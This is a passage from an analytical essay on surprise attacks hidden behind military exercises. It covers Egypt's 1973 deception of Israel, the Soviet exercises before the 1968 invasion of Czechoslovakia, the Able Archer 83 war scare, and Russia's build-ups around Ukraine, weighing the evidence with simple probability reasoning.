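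The cost of Israel's alert is often given as $10 million. Sadat's memoirs attribute the figure to Dayan, who was still defence minister in 1973, and quote him as saying that Sadat had made him mobilise twice at that price, so he did not take the third time seriously. Other accounts give larger sums. Sadat enjoyed the story and had reason to embellish it, and the remark is hard to reconcile with what Dayan was saying in September 1973. The money also paid for the new division and the forward depots, which remained after the alert ended.

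### Did Egypt mean to attack in May?

Many Israelis came to believe that the Blue-White alert had deterred an attack. If so, the warning looked false only because Elazar acted on it, and he was right to do so. But this assumes that Sadat intended to attack and that the alert changed his mind.

Some evidence supports the first condition. By one account, Sadat meant to fight in May but agreed to wait because President Hafez al-Assad of Syria wanted time to absorb new Soviet tanks and missiles. Hanan Shai, in *Golda Meir* (2020), argues that Soviet pressure delayed a war that Egypt and Syria had planned. Neither explanation includes the Israeli alert as a cause of the delay. Sadat wrote in his memoirs that he had no intention of attacking in May and staged the preparations to mislead Israel, though he might well have presented a postponement as a trick after the surprise succeeded.

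*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013), an article that uses minutes of the government and General Staff, rejects the deterrence explanation. It argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring and took their measures for the medium and long term. It claims that even the call-up of reservists was for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. In this account, the alarm began when Egypt received Mirage fighters from Libya and Hunters from Iraq, which could reach Israel's interior and so arguably met the Concept's condition for war.

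The table sets out what each possibility would mean.

| What Egypt was doing in May | The warning was | The Israeli alert | What Israel should have concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to attack, then postponing for Syrian or Soviet reasons | Correct when given | Made no difference | The sources are good, so expect a new date |
| Planning to attack, then holding back because Israel was ready | Correct and self-negating | Prevented a war | Mobilise again next time |
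| Staging preparations with no intention of attacking | Wrong | Was what Egypt wanted | Find a sign that separates staging from war |

The first row fits the evidence best, and the second has the least support. Tovy leaves the question open, and the Egyptian archives that might settle it are closed. Zeira's forecast of no war in May would have come true in all three cases, so its success is almost no evidence that his reasoning was sound.

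Tovy writes that Zeira's standing in the army rose once the expected date had passed without an attack. Shai thinks the April forecast did more than anything else to strengthen the belief that Egypt and Syria were afraid to fight. Handel described this danger in his work on surprise, writing that the more often an intelligence service has been right, the less anyone questions it.

Still, May did not simply lull Israel's leaders. The 2013 article describes how that spring's discussions led to a government directive telling the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. The army's leaders did not act on it when the time came.

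### Tahrir 41

The Egyptian army announced Tahrir 41 for 1–7 October. Its orders described crossing the canal and conquering all of Sinai within seven days. Israeli officers knew that Egypt could not do this, so the orders looked to them like proof that Egypt was only holding an exercise.

By Tovy's count, Egypt called up about 140,000 reservists on 27 September, and on 4 October it announced the release of many of them. Copple puts the number released at 20,000. If both figures are right, six out of seven stayed, and the front-line divisions consisted mostly of regular soldiers anyway. The bridging equipment was harder to hide because each convoy needed hundreds of vehicles. The Egyptians had therefore started weeks earlier, driving convoys to the canal and back several times and leaving some equipment behind on each trip.

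Soldiers strolled along the canal bank without helmets, fished and swam. Units drew up lists of men who wanted to make the pilgrimage to Mecca and sent them over open radio channels for the Israelis to hear. Division commanders learned on 3 October when the attack would take place, and brigade and battalion commanders learned on 5 October. Until then most of the army believed it was on exercise, so an intercepted conversation or a captured private would have confirmed the cover story.

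### What the Israelis saw in the last week

Israel was more worried about Syria at first, because the Syrian army stood close to Israeli villages on the Golan Heights with no canal in between. On 24 September General Yitzhak Hoffi, who commanded the northern front, reported that the Syrians were massing tanks and anti-aircraft missiles there in unprecedented numbers. Dayan visited two days later and came to think a limited Syrian attack was a real possibility. The Israeli army sent another armoured brigade to the Golan and laid new minefields.

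On 30 September the Israeli General Staff concluded that Egypt was not going to war, and that Syria would therefore do no more than raid the northern Golan or fight for a day. Analysts could also explain the Syrian build-up as defensive, because Israeli pilots had shot down twelve Syrian fighters on 13 September and Syria might well have feared another air battle.

Some of the signs were poor evidence of war because any large crossing exercise would have produced them. Others were much more likely to appear before an attack than during an exercise.

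| Sign | Innocent explanation | Expected in an exercise? |
|---|---|---|
| Troops, guns and bridges at the canal | Tahrir 41 | Yes |
| Call-up of Egyptian reservists | Tahrir 41, with some already going home | Yes |
| Syrian tanks and missiles near the Golan | Fear of an Israeli attack, or a planned raid | No, but possible without a war |
| Soviet advisers' families leaving, 4–5 October | None that satisfied the analysts | No |
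| Egyptian warships sailing to Tobruk in Libya, 5 October | Possibly naval training | Unlikely |
| Egyptian airliners flying empty to Libya, 5 October | A change of schedule | No |

The Soviet evacuation was the best sign of war that Israel had in time to act. In minutes reported by Israel National News, Zeira told the General Staff that he did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had landed in Egypt and Syria. Elsewhere in the released minutes, quoted by Ynetnews, he admitted that there were more question marks than the day before but still rated the likelihood of war "low and even lower than low", an estimate that Elazar accepted.

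Either Zeira or Elazar also told Meir on 5 October that they had no sufficient proof that the enemy did not intend to attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Yom Kippur War declassified* attributes the remark to Zeira, and The Australian Jewish News' *'Wrong assessments'* attributes it to Elazar. Whoever said it was applying the right test, because a defender who needs two days to call up reserves cannot wait for proof that an attack is coming.

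Five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria in the research division thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who received the division's estimates didn't know this. The division's last major report listed many warning signs but called war improbable, in paragraph 40, because Egypt's view of the balance of forces had not changed. At the beginning of October, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in the southern command, wrote that the exercise might be a cover for war, but his superior did not pass the paper on.

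Outsiders had less information but sometimes did as well. In May, Roger Merrick, a US State Department analyst, put the chance of war within six months at better than even unless Washington launched a credible peace initiative, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown*. King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel in September to see Meir, but people still dispute whether he explicitly warned her, according to Brookings' *Enigma*.

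American alarm on the eve of the war faded after a visit to the Israeli army. According to records published by INSS (2023), the American ambassador, Kenneth Keating, told Meir that Washington's first telegram had been close to panic, but that the Israelis had then given the embassy's attaché a reassuring briefing. An American estimate that drew on that briefing could not serve as an independent check on Zeira's, which is the kind of false confirmation Grabo warned about.

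The clearest warnings came last. Nearly 24 hours before the attack, Zeira received a message that Egypt and Syria were about to strike. The Times of Israel reports that he kept it from the government for more than ten hours. That night Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, met the Egyptian official Ashraf Marwan in London. Marwan was Nasser's son-in-law and had been spying for Israel for years.

The Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* translates Zamir's report of the meeting. Marwan gave the date and the depth of the planned advance, put the chance of an attack at 99%, and described the warships and airliners. On 5 October, planes due to fly from London and Munich to Cairo had flown to Benghazi empty, leaving their passengers at the airports, so part of the evidence was public.

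The Israelis reminded him of an earlier report that Egypt might turn a large exercise into a war, and he said this was now happening. Israeli intelligence had therefore already heard of the deception Egypt used to surprise it.

### How much did conditioning contribute?

Israeli observers recorded the build-up in detail but discounted what they saw. Since they did notice it, habituation explains little. The usual explanations are the exercises, the Concept (Israeli intelligence's assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it had the long-range aircraft or missiles to strike deep into Israel), and too much trust in secret sources.

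Judging by the earlier model, the exercises could have influenced the decision whether to mobilise but should not have settled it. An analyst who counted up to eleven harmless Tahrir exercises since 1968 would, by Laplace's rule, put the chance that the next was real at 1 in 13. With the model's invented costs, that is just low enough to ignore. An analyst who instead counted war scares would have had only two, in December 1972 and May 1973, and would have put the chance at 1 in 4, which is high enough to justify mobilising. Blue-White belonged among the war scares, and October did too once the Soviet families began to leave.

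The Syrian front offers a rough test of how much the exercises mattered, because Syria had no exercise to use as cover. Hoffi and Dayan saw the danger there, but the General Staff expected a raid at most because it thought Syria would not fight without Egypt. The Concept, rather than the exercises, can explain that conclusion. Paragraph 40 also supports this explanation. It described the Egyptian deployment as looking like preparation for attack, but the reason it gave for discounting this was the balance of forces, not past exercises.

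The Concept alone does not explain October either, since Israel took precautions in April under the same theory and the same intelligence chief. It had a written directive to be ready by the end of the summer, and the Mirages and Hunters had undermined the theory's main condition. In October, unlike in April, Israel had a ready explanation for each movement on the canal and remembered that Zeira had recently been right. The exercises probably worked by giving people who already thought war unlikely a reason not to reconsider.

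Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, argues that the main error was the failure of Dayan and others to revise their low opinion of Arab armies. Using the report of the Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, he argues that by late September they had largely accepted that the Arabs might attack despite being weaker. He concedes that they changed their minds more slowly about Sinai, where one would expect the exercises to have had their effect, than about the Golan.

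His argument also explains why Elazar responded as he did. On 5 October he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced both fronts, although Zeira still thought war very unlikely. Shmuel Even, in INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, considers this sensible risk management that fell far short, because neither Elazar nor Dayan saw how hard it would be for the regular army to hold out until the reserves arrived. They relied on the alert and reinforcements because they thought these would be enough. Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of military intelligence, adds in *Interlude* that some also feared full mobilisation would cause escalation, as Grabo had warned it could.

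Trust in secret sources contributed to the mistaken estimate. Much of the evidence for the Concept had come from Marwan, who had reported truthfully that Sadat wanted long-range weapons before fighting. That report became outdated when Sadat changed his plan. Tovy relies heavily on a later book about the estimate by Aryeh Shalev, who ran the research division in 1973 and lost his post after the Agranat report. Shalev had a personal stake in the subject, but he also knew better than most how the estimate was made.

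Zeira also expected to receive better indications before any attack. Israel had secretly installed listening devices on Egyptian communications, and Uri Bar-Joseph argues that Zeira left them switched off for most of the crisis while Elazar and Dayan believed they were working. Suppose the devices would pick up a coming attack 90% of the time and the chance of war is otherwise one half. If they are on and pick up nothing, that chance falls to 1 in 11, but if they are off, it is still one half. A leader who didn't know they were off would have felt far safer than he was.

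Zeira later claimed that Marwan was a double agent, which the Mossad denies. If that were true, the alarms of 1972 and 1973 would have been deliberate conditioning through a trusted source, a subtler method than exercises. But a double agent would have had no good reason to reveal the true date the night before, even if he expected Israel to have too little time to act on it.

### Why Israel did not strike first

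Zamir's warning reached Meir at 03:50 on 6 October. The army had counted on 24 to 48 hours' notice to call up its reserves, but it got about ten. The Egyptians attacked at about 14:00, although the Israelis had expected them towards evening.

At 08:05 Meir met Dayan, Elazar, Zeira and two other ministers. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* describes two disagreements. Elazar wanted a broad mobilisation and Dayan a partial one, and Meir sided with Elazar. Elazar also wanted the air force to strike first and destroy the Syrian air force and missiles. According to minutes reported in Ynet's *Morning of Yom Kippur War*, he said a first strike would give Israel a huge advantage and save many lives. Dayan opposed it. Meir admitted that the idea tempted her, but in the end she opposed it too.

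Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, decided against a preemptive strike because she expected to need American weapons and diplomatic help within days. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had advised two Israeli ambassadors never to let Israel look like the side that started a war. At 10:15 a.m. on October 6, Meir promised Kenneth Keating, the US ambassador, that Israel would not strike first. Kissinger passed the promise to the Soviets and Egyptians and told an Israeli diplomat that it was now a commitment.

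She had judged Washington correctly. That morning the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told colleagues that if the Israelis had not started the fighting, it was "the first time in 20 years", according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office.

With the losses that the earlier model assumes for mid-May 1967, when Israel also expected American opposition, a first strike is never worthwhile, even if the chance of attack is 99%. But if an attack on a mobilised army means a loss of 50 instead of 40, the defender should strike once the chance passes 80%. Meir's choice therefore depended on how well the army would hold. With only part of the reserves in place, the true loss was higher than her generals assumed.

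The benefit of a strike was uncertain too. Dayan had warned in December 1972 that Egypt's new anti-aircraft weapons would cost Israel planes and pilots, and in the first days of the war they did. In *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War*, Doran argues that Israel's leaders might have acted much the same even with more warning, because they would still have underestimated the attack. That may be true of the first strike, but it is less convincing about the reserves, since Meir ordered a broad call-up within hours of learning that war was close, and an extra day would have put many more reservists at the front.

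Marwan had suggested a third course, thinking Israel might stop the attack by broadcasting the plan so that the Egyptian command would know it had lost surprise, and Zamir recommended considering this. He also reported that the Egyptians were puzzled by Israel's lack of response, and wondered whether the Israelis were confident of destroying the attackers or did not understand what was happening. Meir asked Keating to let Egypt and Syria know that Israel was aware of their plans, but by then the attack was less than four hours away. If an earlier broadcast had stopped the attack, Israelis would probably have counted October as another false alarm.

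## Soviet manoeuvres of 1968 and NATO's Able Archer exercise of 1983

In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union held repeated exercises in and around Czechoslovakia, then invaded on the night of 20–21 August, which gave Egypt's planners an example to follow in 1973. In 1983 NATO rehearsed a nuclear war in its Able Archer exercise, and Soviet commanders put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared an attack under cover of the exercise.

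### Three exercises around Czechoslovakia

In January 1968 Alexander Dubček became leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party and began the reforms known as the Prague Spring. Soviet leaders feared that the reforms would spread. They also worried about the Czechoslovak army, which the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact needed for an attack on southern Germany in any war with NATO. According to an overview by the CIA (2009), Soviet troops gathered near the border in late March, and on 9 May observers saw others moving through Poland towards Czechoslovakia. The agency thought the first move was a precaution and the second was meant to frighten Dubček into slowing his reforms.

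The Pact had already planned a staff exercise in Czechoslovakia, named Šumava, for September. According to *Veliteľsko-štábne cvičenie Šumava 1968* (Turza, 1991), a study by a Czechoslovak army major, the Pact's commander, Marshal Ivan Yakubovsky, asked in April to hold it in the first half of the year. The Czechoslovak generals wanted to keep to September because political changes had unsettled their army, but Dubček agreed to the earlier date to show that he was a loyal ally. In mid-June the CIA (1968) reported that the Pact had moved the exercise because of the "situation" in Czechoslovakia.

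The Soviet force in Šumava then grew from 5,773 soldiers on 20 June to 15,995 by 24 June, with 68 tanks and over 40 jets. The Czechoslovak prime minister, Oldřich Černík, had approved a request for more soldiers on 20 June. Prague had tried to calm the public. At the beginning of June, the CIA (1968) noted, the Defence Ministry broadcast unusually detailed plans that played down the role of regular troops.

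The exercise ended on 30 June, but the Soviet troops stayed. The N.Z. Press Association's *Pact Exercises No Date For End Of Withdrawal* reported on 12 July that the Pact had only just announced the end of the manoeuvres, 11 days after Czechoslovak officials had. The defence minister and Černík wrote to ask when the troops would go, but the Soviet side did not reply. The withdrawal began on 13 July. Ten days later 5,500 soldiers were still in the country, with as many tanks as in June. Turza thinks the last troops had probably left by the end of July.

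By then a second exercise had begun just outside Czechoslovakia, and a third followed it without a day's gap.

| Exercise | Dates, 1968 | Declared subject | Possible use in an invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Šumava | Ended 30 June, but troops stayed into late July | Headquarters and communications | Knowledge of roads, border crossings and airfields |
| Niemen | 23 July–10 August | Supply and rear services | Reservists, civilian lorries and stocks of supplies |
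| Skyshield | 11–20 August | Air defence | Air defences at readiness until the night of the invasion |

The Šumava exercise was particularly useful to the visiting forces, who surveyed training areas and airfields, built radio links across Czechoslovakia and brought their convoys in through six border crossings. On 17 June the Czechoslovaks gave them full details of nine more airfields for flight safety.

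### How observers read the manoeuvres

CIA analysts found Niemen the most ominous of the three, because it involved calling up reservists and taking lorries from the civilian economy. When the Soviet troops left Czechoslovakia, Western observers noticed that they halted just over the border and left their road signs in place. The signs were a good clue that this was more than an exercise, since an army that has finished one doesn't need its route markers. In early August CIA analysts wrote that the Soviet command had taken about two weeks to complete its preparations for an invasion.

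Most American analysts still expected restraint. Soviet leaders had just held talks with Dubček, and a mild joint statement on 3 August suggested that the crisis was over. By the CIA's account, the Soviet leaders decided to invade only on 18 August. The analysts were therefore right about the preparations and could not have known of the decision before that date.

The clearest evidence came from an American satellite, which photographed Soviet vehicles marked with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones, but nobody recovered the film until after the invasion.

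On 20 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told President Lyndon Johnson that an emergency meeting of Soviet leaders probably meant an invasion. Johnson replied that the meeting was about the United States. Unlike Helms, he knew that the two countries were due to announce arms talks the next day. Soviet special forces landed at Prague airport that night, and about 250,000 Pact troops followed.

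This account shows little sign that the exercises had dulled Western judgement. Johnson attributed the meeting to the arms talks, without citing past false alarms, and the CIA never withdrew its warning. An analyst who had counted four build-ups since March that came to nothing would, by Laplace's rule, still have put the chance that the next was real at 1 in 6, enough to justify preparing in the earlier model. However, the account is the CIA's review of its own performance. An in-house history by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, gives "yes and no" as the answer to whether 1968 was an intelligence failure.

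The 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia is a poor test of whether repeated exercises dull a defender, because the Western powers were not going to fight for the country however much warning they had. The exercises more clearly shortened the time needed to invade. With troops, supplies and routes ready, the Soviet Union could invade two days after deciding to, so even a fully alert defender would have had little time to react.

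### Able Archer 83

A government that has hidden an invasion behind exercises may suspect others of doing the same. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, claimed that the Soviet Union had such suspicions about NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983.

Tensions were already high when Able Archer began. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and the United States was about to base new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Older Soviet commanders also remembered the German surprise attack of 1941.

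Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the orders for using nuclear weapons. Miles's 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't*, based largely on Warsaw Pact archives, describes the 1983 scenario. In it, proxy wars in the Middle East spread to Europe, and Soviet forces cross into West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO replies in kind and then launches a few nuclear strikes on Eastern Europe. When these fail to stop the advance, it launches an all-out nuclear attack.

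The World's *Declassified document shows how close US and Soviet Union came* (2015) lists features that were reportedly new in the 1983 exercise. NATO went through a full simulated release of nuclear weapons, and its warplanes carried realistic dummy warheads. The planners had also planned roles for the US defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and perhaps the president. Other accounts, such as Military Wiki's *Able Archer 83*, add new codes, radio silences and the participation of heads of government.

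Miles disputes parts of this list. The White House kept President Reagan and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise to make clear it was only a rehearsal, and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, spent that week in ordinary meetings. East German officers knew the script beforehand. A Soviet general later said that his side listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear command network and expected to recognise a real order. If so, Soviet officers had their own way to tell the exercise from a real attack.

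### How RYaN was supposed to work

RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", was a Soviet-led programme to detect preparations for a surprise strike. The heads of the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services discussed it in May 1982, and the KGB sent preliminary instructions to some of its foreign posts in February 1983.

The KGB planned to collect many small signs and have a computer weigh them together. Political signs included full car parks at government buildings and officials suddenly leaving dinners. Military signs included extra maintenance of nuclear missiles and the issue of protective suits. The KGB also planned to watch for blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, transfers of money to Swiss banks, and museums moving their treasures to safety. The final list, settled only in 1986, had 292 entries.

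A list this long will produce alarms in peacetime. Suppose each sign appears for innocent reasons one week in 50. In an ordinary week about six of the 292 would appear, and a week with none would come about once in seven years. An analyst therefore has to look for more signs than usual at once. But that calculation assumes the signs are independent, and a large exercise can produce many of them together.

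The reporting rules made this worse. Gordievsky said that KGB posts had to pass on alarming information even when they did not believe it. Headquarters therefore received the signs of war it had asked for, and could take them as confirmation. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body that advises the White House on intelligence, called this a "self-reinforcing cycle" and considered RYaN a major factor in the Soviet reaction.

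Miles argues that RYaN was too unfinished in 1983 to have had this effect. Scientists at a KGB research institute were still working on it, and its overseers were still arguing about which signs to include. Barely a month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the central decisions had not been made. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, thought the programme a waste of time. Miles makes a good case that leaders would not have trusted its assessment. But the posts could send home worrying reports before a computer was ready to weigh them, so an unfinished RYaN may still have added to the anxiety.

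### The Soviet alert

The fullest account of the Soviet response comes from documents that the State Department published in 2021. According to a December 1983 NSA message cited there, Marshal Pavel Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet air forces, had ordered an alert of the whole 4th Air Army in Poland, which included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons.

Soviet air units in East Germany were also on alert. The War Zone's *Misinterpretation of 1983 NATO Exercise Led to the Soviets Arming 100 Jets* reports that each regiment in the fighter-bomber divisions had orders to arm one squadron with nuclear bombs. When the aircraft of a squadron at Neuruppin developed an unexpected weight and balance problem, American analysts inferred that the squadron had loaded the bombs.

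The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* adds that, according to the board, the Soviet Union suspended air traffic and raised readiness throughout its forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, then deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff, later denied that there had been a general alert. Some missile bases did raise their readiness, but their officers were told it was because of the public holiday on 7 November.

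The CIA played down the danger, but in *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots* it still described an "abnormally high alert posture" in response to a routine exercise. The dispute is mainly about the reason for this alert.

### Did Soviet leaders fear an attack?

In May 1984 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a real danger of imminent war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed in February 1990, reporting that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board said that Soviet military leaders might have been seriously concerned that Able Archer was cover for an attack, but that the depth of their concern was hard to judge.

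The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that obtained the report's release in 2015 after a 12-year effort, called it the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real. Others already believed this. In The National Interest's *In 1983, Russia and America Came to the Brink*, a writer whose 2013 study drew on 57 American intelligence documents welcomed the report as support for his own frightening account.

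Miles objects that these writers relied on Western documents, which can show only what Western officials thought Soviet leaders feared. Their evidence from the Soviet side came largely from Gordievsky. He remembered an urgent KGB telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it in the archives, and KGB officers who were in Washington at the time do not recall it.

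The Soviet leadership also did not behave as if it expected war. The Politburo, its highest decision-making body, discussed mostly domestic matters when it met on 15 and 24 November, although it had held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said that the exercise never came before the Politburo. A well-placed East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. According to Miles, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons. A government afraid of a hidden attack would have kept its forces ready at that point.

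Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Officials who denied years later that there had been a panic had reputations to protect, and the KGB's archives are mostly closed. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was too ill to attend the Politburo, although his bodyguards said there were no emergency visits to his bedside. The date of 9 November is uncertain. The title of the NSA message gives 2–11 November, which could refer to the alert or the exercise, and The Week says the alert ended when Able Archer did. If the alert lasted until 11 November, the argument from its timing fails.

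In 2018 the National Security Archive released Soviet documents that partly answer Miles's objection. They include a speech Andropov gave as head of the KGB, found in Ukrainian archives, warnings at Politburo level about the autumn exercises, and a 1984 article on NATO manoeuvres from the General Staff's journal. The archive concludes that senior figures feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees". The documents make it harder to claim that nobody in Moscow was worried, but they do not show that anyone was close to ordering a strike. A leader can also warn that exercises are dangerous without thinking that one of them hides an attack.

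In *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's article, the political scientist Torigian (2021) accepts Miles's account but asks how severe a test the exercise was. If Soviet officers knew it was routine, their calm is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to something less familiar. Torigian thinks the false alarm of 26 September 1983 may be more revealing. That night Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false, and according to Miles the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says instead that Petrov did not inform his superiors. Only Miles's version would show that the high command itself was ready to dismiss an alarm.

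The evidence that Soviet air forces went on a real alert is much stronger than the evidence that Soviet leaders planned a pre-emptive strike. In terms of the earlier model, some commanders thought an attack likely enough to prepare for, but there is no good evidence that the leaders came near the threshold for striking first.

Warsaw Pact intelligence services had watched Able Archer in earlier years and noted its growing size without alarm. This familiarity would have helped NATO launch a surprise attack, but NATO had no such plan in 1983, and the familiarity probably made the Pact less likely to panic.

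### General Perroots's advice

NATO did not mean Able Archer to deceive or frighten anyone. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe in 1983, described the context of the exercise as "relatively benign" in his *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989). Soviet officers could see the dummy weapons and simulated orders, but not NATO's intentions.

In early November Perroots learned that Soviet aircraft in East Germany were on alert and loading weapons. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether American forces should prepare in response. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *That Time an Airman Accidentally Prevented a Nuclear Apocalypse*, Perroots advised watching carefully but said there was "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture".

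If Minter had armed his aircraft, the Soviets would have seen real weapons being loaded during a rehearsal of nuclear war. His precaution would have seemed to confirm that the exercise was cover for an attack, and the Soviet response could in turn have alarmed NATO. In a statement quoted by the National Security Archive in 2021, Perroots asked what might have happened if the Americans had begun a precautionary build-up that day.

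He gave his advice without knowing the full extent of the Soviet alert, so his decision was partly good judgement and partly luck. The NSA did not report on the air army in Poland until December, and that information might have changed his mind.

Waiting for better evidence was disastrous for Israel in October 1973 because its defence depended on calling up its reserves in time. The United States had missile submarines that would have survived a surprise attack even if its aircraft in Germany were not ready, so raising the alert offered less protection and carried a greater risk of provocation. If Miles is right, the Soviets were never close to striking first, and Perroots's restraint averted less than his admirers believe. The fact that no war followed is consistent with both views.

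### Announcing exercises in advance

Governments can reduce both dangers by telling each other about exercises beforehand. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European states, the United States and Canada agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, but they did not have to invite observers, so the notice could mean little. Hansard (1984), the record of the British Parliament, records that on 6 June 1984 the Soviet Union announced an exercise of 60,000 troops to begin on 28 June and invited no observers.

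The Stockholm Document of 1986 went further, requiring 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, observers at the larger ones, and yearly calendars of planned exercises. It also allowed inspections that the host could not refuse. The Vienna Document, first agreed in 1990 and revised several times since, later lowered the troop threshold to 9,000.

Advance notice of exercises limits panic because neighbours do not have to guess why troops are moving. It also keeps defenders from getting too used to false alarms, because a departure from the announced plan helps them tell a real threat from a routine exercise. Under such rules, Šumava's growth in its last days of preparation and the tanks that stayed after its announced end would both have stood out, and inspectors could have counted the forces involved. But Czechoslovakia had dates and still could not make the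 troops leave, and Egypt announced its exercise in 1973 before attacking under cover of it.

The rules also have gaps. They do not require advance notice of exercises that are called without warning to the troops taking part. They would not have covered Able Archer either, because the thresholds count troops and heavy weapons in the field and Able Archer was mainly an exercise for headquarters. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise a year, but only if it involved heavy bombers.

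## Russia's build-ups around Ukraine and Hamas's drills, 2021–2023

Russia massed troops around Ukraine in the spring of 2021 without attacking, massed a larger force from that autumn, and invaded on 24 February 2022. Hamas, the Islamist movement that had ruled Gaza since 2007, rehearsed raids on Israeli positions, partly in public, before it attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The American and British governments warned of the invasion of Ukraine even though the first build-up had not led to an attack. Israeli commanders saw signs of an attack on the night before 7 October but explained them away, mainly because they had seen similar signs before.

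### The build-up of spring 2021

In March and April 2021 Russia moved units from Siberia and the Caucasus to training ranges near Ukraine and to Crimea, which it had seized in 2014. *Russia's Coercive Diplomacy* (Lee 2021) gives an American estimate of 80,000 troops and 48 battalion tactical groups, which are reinforced battalions of several hundred men. Ukrainian officials expected the total to reach 120,000. The American command in Europe raised its alert to the highest level, and President Joe Biden phoned Vladimir Putin.

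American analysts still thought a large invasion unlikely, because Russia had not put in place the field hospitals, spare parts and ammunition it would need. On 22 April, after a landing exercise in Crimea, the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called the whole deployment a successful readiness check and ordered most of the troops home by 1 May. By the count in CSIS's *Unpacking the Russian Troop Buildup along Ukraine's Border*, the deployment had lasted over five weeks, which was long for a readiness check.

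Two weeks later American officials said that only a few thousand soldiers had left. Shoigu had also kept the heavy equipment of one army, including ballistic missile launchers, at the Pogonovo range near Voronezh until an exercise in September. The Jamestown Foundation's *Declared Russian Troops Pull Out* had advised "a heavy dose of skepticism" about the withdrawal and expected most of the troops to stay.

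In CSIS's *The Russian and Ukrainian Spring 2021 War Scare*, the Ukrainian analyst Mykola Bielieskov gave a less alarming explanation for the soldiers who stayed near the border. Almost 87,000 Russian soldiers were already there before the build-up, because Russia had built permanent bases in the area after 2014. If the total peaked at 100,000–120,000, as Ukraine claimed, Russia had added at most about 33,000. By Ukrainian estimates it withdrew 12,000. Most of the soldiers who stayed had therefore never been part of the build-up. The equipment at Pogonovo had been part of it, however, and would make the next build-up quicker.

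### From autumn to the invasion

By early November 90,000 Russian troops were near the border again, according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). *When Russia Went to War* (Muzyka, 2022) traces the movements from open sources. The army whose equipment had stayed at Pogonovo moved to Yelnya, near Smolensk, to make room for a tank army from the Moscow region. Russia also formed a new regiment near Ukraine with equipment from storage, which Muzyka considers a key sign of intent. The number of battalion tactical groups near Ukraine rose from 20–25 before March 2021 to 100–120 by February 2022.

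About 20–25 of these groups were in Belarus, north of Kyiv, for an exercise called Allied Resolve. Muzyka compares it to the Šumava exercise of 1968, because both gave troops a reason to enter a country from which they, or others, could later attack. The exercise was due to end on 20 February, but that day the Belarusian defence ministry announced that the Russians would stay.

On 15 February Russia said that some units had finished training and were going home. A false all-clear is useful to an attacker who has already frightened the defender, but outsiders could check this one. General Jim Hockenhull, the head of British defence intelligence, said publicly that he had seen no evidence of a withdrawal and that the build-up was continuing. Muzyka found that Russian units, with their supply and medical troops, were then moving from assembly areas to positions closer to the border.

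The Jamestown Foundation's *Is the Russian Military Stepping Down or Feigning Withdrawal* said that Russia's announced withdrawal might be genuine or a trick, but that Russia could not keep so large a force at high readiness for long and would soon have to use it or stand it down. This limits how often an attacker can repeat a false alarm on such a scale.

| Sign | April 2021 | February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
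| Battalion tactical groups near Ukraine | About 48 | 100–120 |
| Field hospitals and supplies | Missing | Medical and supply units moving up to the border |
| Russian force in Belarus | Not part of the build-up | 20–25 battalion tactical groups |
| Russian public prepared for war | No | No, until Putin recognised two separatist republics in eastern Ukraine on 21 February |

According to Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, Western governments dismissed the threat in spring 2021 because the supporting units and a propaganda campaign in Russia were missing. An analyst who waited for both in 2022 would have had three days' notice. Russia's planners wanted to deceive Ukraine about the invasion, so they did little to prepare public opinion beforehand. An attacker willing to accept the consequences can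 leave out a warning sign like propaganda, but it is harder to invade without fuel and hospitals. Even so, many Russian units crossed the border short of fuel, food and ammunition because secrecy had delayed their orders.

### Why Washington and London warned

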